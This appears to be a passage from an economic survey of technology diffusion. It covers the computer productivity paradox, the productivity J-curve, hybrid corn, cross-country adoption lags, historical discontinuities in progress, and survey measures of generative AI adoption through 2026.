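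Adjusted for performance, microprocessor prices fell by 37.5% a year from 1975 to 1985 and by 26.7% a year from 1985 to 1994, according to Flamm. Hobbyists could buy a computer kit built around a microprocessor in 1975. Ready-made home computers followed in 1977, and IBM's personal computer in 1981. Until then, most business computing ran on large central machines that few employees used directly. In one sample of businesses cited by The New York Review of Books, about 40% invested in computers in 1977 and more than 80% by the late 1990s. The share of American workers who used a computer rose from a quarter in mid-1987 to about half over the following decade.

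Computers' share of business capital rose much less. Oliner and Sichel give the following shares for computers and their accessories, at current prices.

| Year | Share of spending on new equipment and buildings | Share of the value of equipment and buildings in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 1975 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 1980 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| 1985 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| 1993 | 7.6% | 2.0% |

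The second share stayed far below the first because computers lost their value within a few years, compared with decades for buildings. Measured at 1987 prices, computers' share of investment in 1993 was much larger, at 17.8%, because this method values each new machine at the far higher price of the same computing power six years earlier. Oliner and Sichel reject such shares as meaningless because a different base year can produce almost any result.

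### Solow's remark

"You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow famously wrote in the *New York Times* on 12 July 1987. He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. The book argued that programmable machines had revolutionised manufacturing, but said it did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow (1987), in *We'd Better Watch Out*, replied that what felt like a revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan.

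*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year afterwards, while total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9% a year to 0.2%. Output per hour doubles in 24 years at 2.9% growth and in 63 years at 1.1%.

The remark combines two puzzles: why productivity growth slowed after 1973, and why computers did not speed it up again. The economist Zvi Griliches thought the slowdown was a real problem but "not a computer problem". Computers made up less than 1% of business capital when the slowdown began, which supports his view. Most proposed explanations address only the second puzzle.

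### Too few computers

Oliner and Sichel argued that computers were too small a share of capital to do much for the whole economy. They estimated that computers added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth, assuming they earned the same return as other capital after depreciation. Triplett reports that assuming unusually high returns raises such estimates only to 0.3 or 0.4 points. Including software and the staff who ran the machines roughly doubles the 0.16-point estimate. All of these amounts are far below the 1.8-point fall in the growth of output per hour.

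Much of what computers produced also went towards replacing them. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) give the example of a personal computer in 1997, which lost about 30% of its value in a year through ageing and another 34% because new machines became cheaper. Capital in general earned about 4%, so a $1,000 computer had to bring in $680 a year to be worth buying, and $640 of that only made up for its lost value.

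This explanation accounts for output growth better than for total factor productivity. When a firm buys a computer that earns exactly its cost, output rises, but so does the capital that statisticians count as an input, so total factor productivity stays the same. On this view, which Triplett associates with Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, firms replaced other inputs with computers as computers became cheaper, and there was no reason to expect total factor productivity to rise. Triplett objects that output per hour should still have risen as each worker used more equipment, and that its growth had slowed too.

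### Output that nobody counted

Banks and insurers bought many computers, and statisticians have trouble defining what these firms produce. A cash machine that lets customers withdraw money at midnight improves the service, but it may add nothing to recorded output. If computers mostly produced this kind of convenience, the statistics would not capture their benefits.

Some output certainly went uncounted, but only a very large amount could explain the slowdown. Statisticians had always measured services badly, so mismeasurement could make growth appear to fall only if they missed more each year than before. To explain the whole drop in the growth of output per hour, they would have had to miss an additional 1.8% a year. After twenty years, true output per hour would have been 43% higher than the official figure. Oliner and Sichel also tried adding a substantial amount of unrecorded output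 to computers' contribution, but the contribution remained small.

Other critics thought that official figures exaggerated the growth of computing. In government price indexes, a machine with twice the power counted as roughly two machines, but it did not help an office worker type letters any faster. Triplett answers that the typist's own speed was the limit and that buyers had still paid for the extra power. French statisticians who used the same method found similar falls in price. If the critics were right, the puzzle would be smaller, because firms would have acquired less computing power than the official figures showed.

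### Firms that had to reorganise

Paul David's comparison with electric power suggested that computers would raise productivity only after firms had changed how they worked. National figures could hardly test this, so economists turned to data on individual companies. *Computers and Economic Growth* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1994) is one of a series of such studies. In *Paradox Lost?* (1996), the same two economists used data on 367 large American firms from 1987 to 1991 and found that an extra dollar of computer capital went with about 81 cents more output a year. That is not far above the 68 cents per dollar that a personal computer needed to earn in 1997 to justify its price.

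Their later study, *Computing Productivity* (2003), followed 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared growth in each firm's computer capital with growth in its productivity. Over one year, the gains roughly matched what the computers cost. Over five to seven years, they were up to five times as large. If the gains had come from the computers alone, they should have been about the same over any period. The two economists concluded that firms were also investing in new procedures, skills and divisions of responsibility, which took years to complete and did not appear in their accounts as capital.

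Two other things could explain part of this pattern. Errors in the records of a firm's computers obscure a one-year change much more than a seven-year change, so the short-run gain may look too small. Well-managed firms may have bought more computers and also grown more productive for other reasons. The sample contained only large companies, which could afford consultants and programmers more easily than small ones.

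Some economists went further and blamed the slowdown of the 1970s on the cost of learning to use information technology. In their 2000 paper, Oliner and Sichel call this view controversial. They cite Samuel Kortum's doubts about whether such costs were large enough, and Andreas Hornstein's finding that the theoretical result depends heavily on assumptions about how people learn.

### The revival after 1995

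In 1994 Oliner and Sichel predicted that computers would probably not raise growth much in the coming years, because their share of capital would stay small. But from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, output per hour in American business grew by about 2.75% a year, nearly double the average of the previous 25 years. Business investment in computers, adjusted for quality, more than quadrupled.

In 2000, Oliner and Sichel returned to the question with much the same method and got a very different answer. Growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Businesses' greater use of computers, software and communication equipment contributed just under half a point, and faster progress in making computers and the chips inside them contributed about a quarter of a point. Information technology therefore accounted for about two-thirds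 of the rise.

Jorgenson's *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (2001) found a similar division using a broader measure of the economy. Greater use of information technology contributed roughly half a point to a rise of about 0.9 points, and faster progress in making it contributed about a quarter of a point.

These accounts treat making computers and using them differently. A chip factory that gets twice the computing power from the same labour and machinery has raised its total factor productivity. An insurance company that buys computers containing those chips has given each employee more equipment, which raises output per hour but not necessarily total factor productivity. The gains from better organisation that David predicted could be only in the remaining third or so of the rise, along with the effects of every other cause.

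Progress in chips sped up in the late 1990s. Flamm reports that the price of Intel microprocessors, adjusted for performance, fell by 47% a year from early 1993 to late 1995 and by 62% a year over the next four years. Computing power that cost $100 at the end of 1995 therefore cost about $2 at the end of 1999. For memory chips, the annual price decline increased from 12% to 64%. Jorgenson traced the change to chip makers introducing a new generation of technology every two years instead of every three.

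By 2000 Solow had told the *New York Times* that computers now showed up in the productivity statistics. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, however, argued in *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000) that part of the revival was only the usual effect of an economic boom, and that most of the rest came from factories that made computers and other durable goods. He found that the trend in total factor productivity growth had fallen in the remaining 88% of the economy, despite the spending on computers. He thought that electricity and the internal combustion engine had changed daily life and work far more than computers had.

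Later evidence went against Gordon's account of the boom but partly supported his comparison. The economy entered a recession in 2001 and firms cut their spending on computers, yet productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. Stiroh found in 2002 that productivity growth had sped up most after 1995 in the industries that had invested most heavily in information technology before then, and many of these used computers rather than made them. But Gordon later estimated that even between 1994 and 2004, total factor productivity grew only a little over half as fast as it had from 1920 to 1970.

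Cheap computing was not enough to revive productivity growth in Britain. *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth* (2003), by Susanto Basu and colleagues, found that British firms had an investment boom similar to that in the United States in the 1990s, yet growth in Britain's total factor productivity slowed. British firms could buy the same chips at the same falling prices. The paper suggests that they were still at the expensive stage of reorganising, although a comparison of only two countries leaves room for many other causes.

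### Why the revival ended

American total factor productivity grew by 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by only 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017. The slowdown began several years before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis cannot have started it. John Fernald of the San Francisco Federal Reserve found that much of the slowdown was in industries that made information technology or used it intensively, the same industries that had led the revival.

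This fits Gordon's argument in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the revival was a one-time gain. Shops installed barcode scanners and linked them to their warehouses, and offices replaced typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers. Once most firms had done so, the extra growth stopped, as it had with electric light. Slower progress in chips may also have contributed to the slowdown. Flamm had warned that the price falls of the late 1990s depended on conditions that were unlikely to last.

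Productivity growth also slowed outside the United States. In his lecture *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) counts slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Many of these countries had never had a productivity revival like the American one, so the end of a computer boom can explain only part of the slowdown.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) combines reorganisation and mismeasurement in one explanation. When a firm builds a warehouse, statisticians count it as output in the year it goes up and as capital in the years that follow. When the firm spends the same amount on retraining its staff and redesigning its procedures, they usually count the spending as neither. This makes productivity look too low while firms are investing and too high when the investment begins to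 raise output.

Take a company with 100 workers, each of whom produces goods worth $100,000 a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and design a new ordering system. The system costs $2 million in lost output and, once finished, brings in an extra $400,000 a year.

| Year | Recorded output | Uncounted investment | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | – | $100,000 |
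| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 4 | $10.4 million | – | $104,000 |
| 5 | $10.4 million | – | $104,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% and later jumps by nearly 16%. In years 2 and 3 the workers produce as much as before, but part of their output is a system that nobody records. From year 4 the company appears to get more from the same inputs, but the extra $400,000 is the return on a $2 million asset missing from its books.

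The same reasoning works for the total factor productivity of a whole economy. Let s_U be uncounted investment as a share of output and g_U its growth rate. Let s_R be the share of income earned by the stock of past uncounted investment, and g_R the growth rate of that stock. Official figures leave s_U × g_U out of output growth and s_R × g_R out of input growth, so approximately

measured growth − true growth = (s_R × g_R) − (s_U × g_U)

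Early in a transition, uncounted investment might equal 1% of output and grow by 20% a year, while the existing stock earns 0.5% of income and grows by 15%. Measured growth is then too low by 0.2 − 0.075 = 0.125 percentage points. Later, investment might be 2% of output and grow by 2% a year, while the stock earns 2.5% of income and grows by 6%. Measured growth is then too high by 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11 points. When both grow at the same slow rate, the error almost disappears, even if firms keep making large uncounted investments.

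For computer hardware and software together, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. If that gap had opened steadily over 25 years, official figures would have understated annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points.

This does not solve Solow's original puzzle. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) found that the gaps for hardware and software became noticeable only in the 1990s, after his remark. Their software estimate also does not place the revival of 1995 to 2004 on the rising part of the J, because software investment was growing so quickly in those years that official figures understated productivity growth. The total gap was still widening in 2017, and only hardware had begun to produce small overstatements. The 2018 version's correction also raised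 growth more before 2004 than afterwards, which made the later slowdown slightly deeper.

The main objection is to the use of share prices to estimate investment that nobody recorded. If investors value a firm at more than the cost of its recorded assets, the difference is taken to include the value of its training, procedures and other unrecorded assets. The 2018 version relies on a 2002 study in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was about $4, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly $4 to $20.

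Investors may also value a firm highly because it faces little competition, or because they are too optimistic, as many were about technology companies in 1999. Extra market value from either cause does not reflect anything the firm produced that statisticians missed. If these causes explained half of the extra market value, the uncounted investment and the correction to productivity would both be half as large.

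## What comparisons across many technologies show

Steam, electric power and computers all took decades to raise productivity. But historians study them because they turned out to matter, and a few famous cases cannot show how long a typical technology takes to spread or why it spreads faster in some places than in others. Economists have tried to find out by tracking one technology across many places, or many technologies at once.

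### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing inbred lines, yields about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to its share of the corn acreage in each state and in smaller districts. He could then describe adoption in each place with three numbers: when it began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off.

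Farmers in some parts of the United States began adopting hybrid corn more than a decade later than those in others. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates the start of adoption in each area to the year hybrids reached 10% of the corn acreage. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South started later mainly because good hybrids for the region did not appear until the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate, and seed companies went first to the districts with the most corn, where they expected to sell the most seed.

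Once farmers could buy suitable seed, profit explained much of the difference in how quickly regions adopted hybrid corn. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels where yields were already high. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Adoption was fastest in and around Iowa and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. Almost no farmer planted hybrids on all his corn land the first time he tried them.

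Profit also helps explain why adoption stopped at different levels in different places. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota the share had levelled off at 30 to 60%. Yields there were so low and unreliable that hybrid seed often did not pay for itself.

Sociologists had explained the adoption of hybrid corn by farmers' education, wealth and personality. Griliches thought such traits could help predict which farmers in a district would adopt first, but that they varied too little between districts to explain why adoption differed from one district to another. He conceded that areas with poor corn usually had poor farmers too, which made it hard to separate the effect of one from the other. The western edge of the Corn Belt was one of the few areas with poor corn where farmers were not especially poor,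 and they were still slow to adopt hybrids.

Profitability also changed over time. Griliches later named the hybrids' growing advantage in yield and their falling price as major drivers of adoption. Hybrid corn was also unusually easy to adopt. A farmer could test it on a few acres and change his mind the next spring, whereas the owner of a steam-powered factory had to rebuild it to get the full benefit of electric motors.

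### How long technologies take to reach a country

Delays between countries are much longer. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. The technologies included steamships, railways, cars, telephones, electricity, personal computers and MRI scanners.

Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew later. Leaving out their adjustments for national income, the model is

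ln(use) = A + g × t + k × ln(t − T)

Here t is the year and T is the year the technology arrived. A differs between countries, while g and k are the same everywhere for a given technology. The last term adds k / (t − T) to the annual growth rate. If k is 1, it adds 20 percentage points five years after arrival and 2 points after fifty. So the more sharply growth is still slowing in a country, the more recently the technology must have arrived there.

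For steam and motor merchant ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates can be far from the first actual use. Mitsubishi was already running steamships in Japan in the 1870s. The curve fits Japan's data badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet.

In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) say they discarded almost a third of their 1,278 estimates because these put adoption more than ten years before the invention. That rule may make the average lag too long, since it removes dates that are much too early but not dates that are much too late. The average lag in the draft was 47 years, and the median was 35.

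The draft also found that lags depended more on the technology, which accounted for 54% of the variation, than on the country, which accounted for 18%. Newer technologies had shorter lags, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

The data may exaggerate this trend because they end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than twenty years, and its average leaves out countries that had not yet adopted it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, later applied a similar method to 31 technologies using more recent data and found an average lag of 41 years, with a very wide range.

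| Technology | Year taken as its invention | Average adoption lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of the fall comes from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues count solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs, but they count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after most of the development work was done. They count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although Americans were already buying electric cars around 1900, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century.

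A wrong starting date distorts comparisons between countries less. If the date is twenty years too late, every country's lag is twenty years too short, but the differences between countries stay the same.

Some recent technologies, such as solar power and electric cars, have also spread slowly. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations' intellectual property agency (WIPO), finds that clean-energy technologies typically need decades to reach even 1% of their markets. Nuclear power in France took 20 years, and direct reduced iron, made without melting the ore, took 60. WIPO stresses how much infrastructure a technology needs. Electric cars needed charging stations, while chatbots could use the existing internet.

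Regulation can slow a technology before it reaches the market and speed up its adoption afterwards. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval. Once approved, modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of American cotton land. In South Africa it took five years, partly because approval there was simpler.

### Arrival without wide use

A technology can reach a country and remain rare there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separated the adoption lag (how late a technology arrives) from the intensity of its use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of use over time, a late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, while low intensity shifts it down because the country uses less of the technology than its income and years of experience with it would suggest.

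Over two centuries, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption shortened faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But non-Western countries used the technologies only about half as intensively as Western ones, and this gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

The widening gap in use may help explain why incomes diverged while technologies spread around the world. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put their measurements of adoption lags and intensity of use into a model of economic growth, which reproduced about three-quarters of this increase. Late adoption mattered most in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use mattered most in the twentieth.

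The model does not explain why use stayed low, because its measure of intensity combines everything that holds back one technology in one country, such as taxes, bad roads or a shortage of credit. Poverty may also be a cause. Comin and Mestieri assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. If demand rises faster than income, low use is partly a result of low income. They found similar patterns when they relaxed this assumption, but that does not settle whether low use or low income came first.

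In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve when the measure includes how much people use them. For example, the share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but the electricity used in each home can keep rising for decades after every home is connected.

Fink and colleagues report that the gap in use has begun to close for technologies invented after 1990. For 4G, they find developing countries 35% ahead of rich ones. However, their three post-1990 technologies are all mobile networks, and the data are counts of people living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage was also unequal for the newer 5G networks, which WIPO reports were available to 74% of Europeans but only 12% of Africans in 2023.

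The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have become powerful more by using new technologies widely than by inventing them first. In a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he contrasts this with the usual view that nations rise by dominating a few new industries. His main example is machine tools between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were ahead of the United States in science and built very sophisticated tools, but American manufacturers used machine tools in far more industries.

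Ding credits American engineering education for much of the difference. After the Morrill Act funded colleges for the "mechanical arts", the number of universities grew from fewer than twenty to more than a hundred within a few decades. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained many, but they concentrated on theory and had weaker ties to industry.

Europe's slow adoption of integrated circuits fits this argument, since European firms could buy American chips and still used fewer of them. But there have been only a few industrial revolutions and a handful of great powers, so it is hard to rule out other explanations, such as the United States' very large home market and plentiful raw materials. Ding's estimate that national productivity responds after about four decades matches electricity well, but steam took twice as long.

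### Sudden jumps in performance

A technology may spread slowly even if its performance improves suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, looked for sudden improvements in the historical record. It measured each one by how many years early it came:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

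Suppose the record length for a bridge span has been growing by 5 metres a year. Ten years after a record of 500 metres, engineers complete a span of 1,100 metres. At that rate, the extra 600 metres would have taken 120 years instead of 10, so the jump is 110 years. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts 37 trends in the AI Impacts study, while the project's main page lists 38. Ten events produced large, robust jumps in these trends. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

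| Year | Event | Measure | Jump, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | altitude reached | 227 |
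| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing | about 350 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A copper-oxide superconductor | highest working temperature | 140 |

Several of these record-breakers were of little practical use. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship, and no one built a larger one for forty years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship could have delivered a long document sooner. The Paris Gun fired small shells very high and very far, but it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

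Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft grew faster year by year after 1903, but none could set a transatlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Nuclear weapons were different because they drew on a newly discovered energy source and had an enormous budget. They also needed a minimum amount of material to work.

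Many important inventions caused no such jump. AI Impacts found none in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin, nor in the performance of communication cables when optical fibre replaced copper. The rate of progress often changed instead. In a later article, AI Impacts reports that telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. Computer hardware was an exception, improving at a steady rate through several changes of technology.

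About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained a large, robust jump. But it chose trends that people had suggested as likely examples, so it treats that figure as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar technologies.

One forecaster tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, ranging from candle-making to spaceflight, and judging each mainly from its encyclopaedia entry. Nineteen had plausibly made a jump at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the plausible or possible jumps looked big (24% of the 50 technologies). The forecaster guessed that about a third of those twelve, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

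The survey's entry on the transistor shows how rough these judgements were. It lists the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor as a possible big jump, on the grounds that it was the first kind suitable for integrated circuits. But the early commercial chips used other transistors, and the MOS type's advantages took years to develop. Without this entry, the number of big jumps falls to eleven.

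In 2021, researchers concerned about the risks of AI debated what such cases imply. One side expected AI to improve gradually, as most technologies do, especially in large industries where many people are looking for improvements. They argued that the Wright brothers could get far ahead because aviation was still a tiny field. The other side replied that the power of a nuclear bomb depended on physics, and that nobody could have predicted it from a list of ships and buildings.

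One participant proposed starting from the historical frequency of jumps, perhaps one in twenty, and moving far from it only for a specific reason, such as a new physical principle. This did not settle the disagreement, because the two sides differed on whether human-level AI would be new in this sense or an improved version of existing systems.

### Missing failures and convenient measures

Failed technologies are largely missing from studies of diffusion. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies with good data from both rich and poor countries, and therefore ones that had spread widely, and assumed that these were representative. There are no long-run national statistics on products like the Army's Micro-Module, which integrated circuits made obsolete within a few years. Technologies that are still spreading very slowly also tend to be left out, so the true average lag could be longer than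 45 years.

A sample of successes is suitable for estimating how long successful technologies take, but it is misleading for judging a technology in its fifth year, which may still fail. Griliches's study has less of this problem because it includes districts where hybrid corn stalled at 30% of the acreage, though the crop succeeded overall.

Studies of sudden jumps have a different problem, which is that the choice of measure can make almost any history look smooth or abrupt. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The size of British warships grew at an accelerating rate before the *Great Eastern*. The ship was about 12 years ahead of the trend if that acceleration is extended, but 400 years ahead if steady percentage growth is assumed.

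Some critics conclude that calling progress "continuous" means little, since a historian can usually find a smooth line in hindsight. European ships, for example, improved gradually over centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. A partial answer is to choose in advance a measure that matters to the people affected, then look for thresholds. Grace points out that a missile must fly extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, and that rockets were improving faster than aircraft. Before 1957, a forecaster who followed both trends could have predicted a jump in the speed of transatlantic weapons, even though past crossings gave no sign of one.

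## How far AI has spread through work and firms, 2022 to 2026

According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, software that writes text, makes images or programs a computer on request, in August 2026. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such software to the general public, less than four years earlier. But the tracker also shows that workers used generative AI during only 5.3% of their working hours, so AI's spread looks very fast when measured by the share of people who use it but slow when measured by the share of working hours.

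### Use at work and at home

The tracker draws on a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. For each round, the survey company Qualtrics recruits about 5,000 people from an online panel of 15 million. The panel is not a random sample of Americans, so the economists set targets for age, education, income and other traits, then weight the answers to match the government's labour survey. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the results also match official figures for hours, earnings and working from home, which they had not used to choose the sample. People who answer online surveys may still be more willing than others to try new software, but the survey's figure for ChatGPT use is close to one from researchers who recruited people by home address and included some without internet access.

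In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of employed respondents answered yes to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", according to Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, covers personal use by all working-age adults.

| | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
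|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who use it for their job | 35.1% | 37.4% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| Adults who use it outside work | 45.9% | 48.6% | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.8% |

The tracker's figure for use at work in August 2026 is 40.5%, which probably reflects a narrower measure rather than a fall in use. Adoption at work is about 44% on the same page. Poleg, a writer who charts the survey, reports that in the second quarter nearly four in ten employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week.

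Among workers, the ratio of generative AI users to non-users rose by 53% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. On a logistic curve, that gives b = 0.42 and a takeover time of about ten years. Measuring from the first survey, in the third quarter of 2024, gives about fifteen years, because use at work hardly grew for the first nine months. On either curve, half of workers would be using generative AI by about the start of 2027.

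The share of adults who use generative AI for any purpose is growing more slowly than before. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that the share had risen by 10 percentage points in a year to 54.6%. It has risen by about six points since.

### Computers and the internet at the same age

The Census Bureau asked Americans similar questions about computers and the internet, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares the answers with those for AI. Of employed adults, 25% used a computer at work in 1984, 37% in 1989, 46% in 1993 and 56% in 2003. These dates are a few years earlier than the estimate in The New York Review of Books, which had computer use reaching a quarter of workers in 1987.

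AI has spread faster than computers did, but how much faster depends on the starting date. The paper gives three dates for each technology: the breakthrough, the first usable product, and a mass standard. It counts from the first usable product. The table also counts from the other two dates, using the same surveys, in which 46% of workers used computers and 45% used AI.

| Count from | Years for computers | Years for AI | AI's speed relative to computers |
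|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (microprocessor, 1971; AlexNet, 2012) | 22 | 13.5 | 1.6 times |
| First usable product (home computers, 1977; GPT-2, 2019) | 16 | 7.25 | 2.2 times |
| Mass standard (IBM PC, 1981; ChatGPT, 2022) | 12 | 3.5 | 3.4 times |

The Harvard tracker's claim that generative AI took a third as long as the personal computer is close to the figure in the last row. If both technologies are counted from the 1950s, AI took longer, at about 70 years compared with about 40 for computers.

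The internet is a closer match. It opened to commercial use in 1995, and 16% of employed adults used it at work in 1997, 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001. AI took about as long after GPT-2 to reach that level. Between 1997 and 2001, the internet's share rose along a curve with a takeover time of about 13 years. That curve would have brought it to 59% in 2003, but the actual figure was still 42%. A change in the survey questions may explain some of the abrupt jump between 2000 and 2001, but the stall afterwards is a reason for caution about any date for AI based on two years of data.

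AI's lead over older technologies is larger at home. Between 39 and 45% of adults used generative AI in its fifth and sixth years, again counted from the first usable product. Internet access had reached a similar share of households by its fifth year, computers by their 22nd and electric service by its 26th. This comparison favours AI in one respect, because most people could open a chatbot on a device they already owned, whereas a family had to buy a computer or have its house wired. AI therefore spread quickly partly because households and employers had spent decades buying computers and connecting them.

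### Firms

Firms report less use than workers do. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million American businesses in rotating groups, and about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. At first the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025.

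In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%. EIG, an American research group, points out that the old wording left out uses such as writing marketing material or organising tax records. Joining the two series would therefore show a surge that did not happen. Under the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% until early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and reached 24% in October.

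AI use rose over the winter among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. In early May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, puts the share at 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

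Executives report much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the managers used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. More than 90% reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee.

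Payment records also suggest wide adoption. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, which issues payment cards to companies, so it would cover Ramp's customers rather than a random sample of firms.

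### Why the surveys disagree

In November 2025, estimates of AI adoption from American surveys ranged from 17% to 78%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, attributes most of the gap to who or what each survey counts. The Census Bureau counts a bakery with four employees and a bank with 40,000 as one firm each. The American part of the executive survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, weights firms by employment, so its 78% is roughly the share of workers whose firms use AI.

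The effect of weighting is easy to calculate from the distribution of firms and jobs that Allen gives. The rates of AI use in the last column are hypothetical.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50–249 | 4.1% | 17.3% | 25% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40% |

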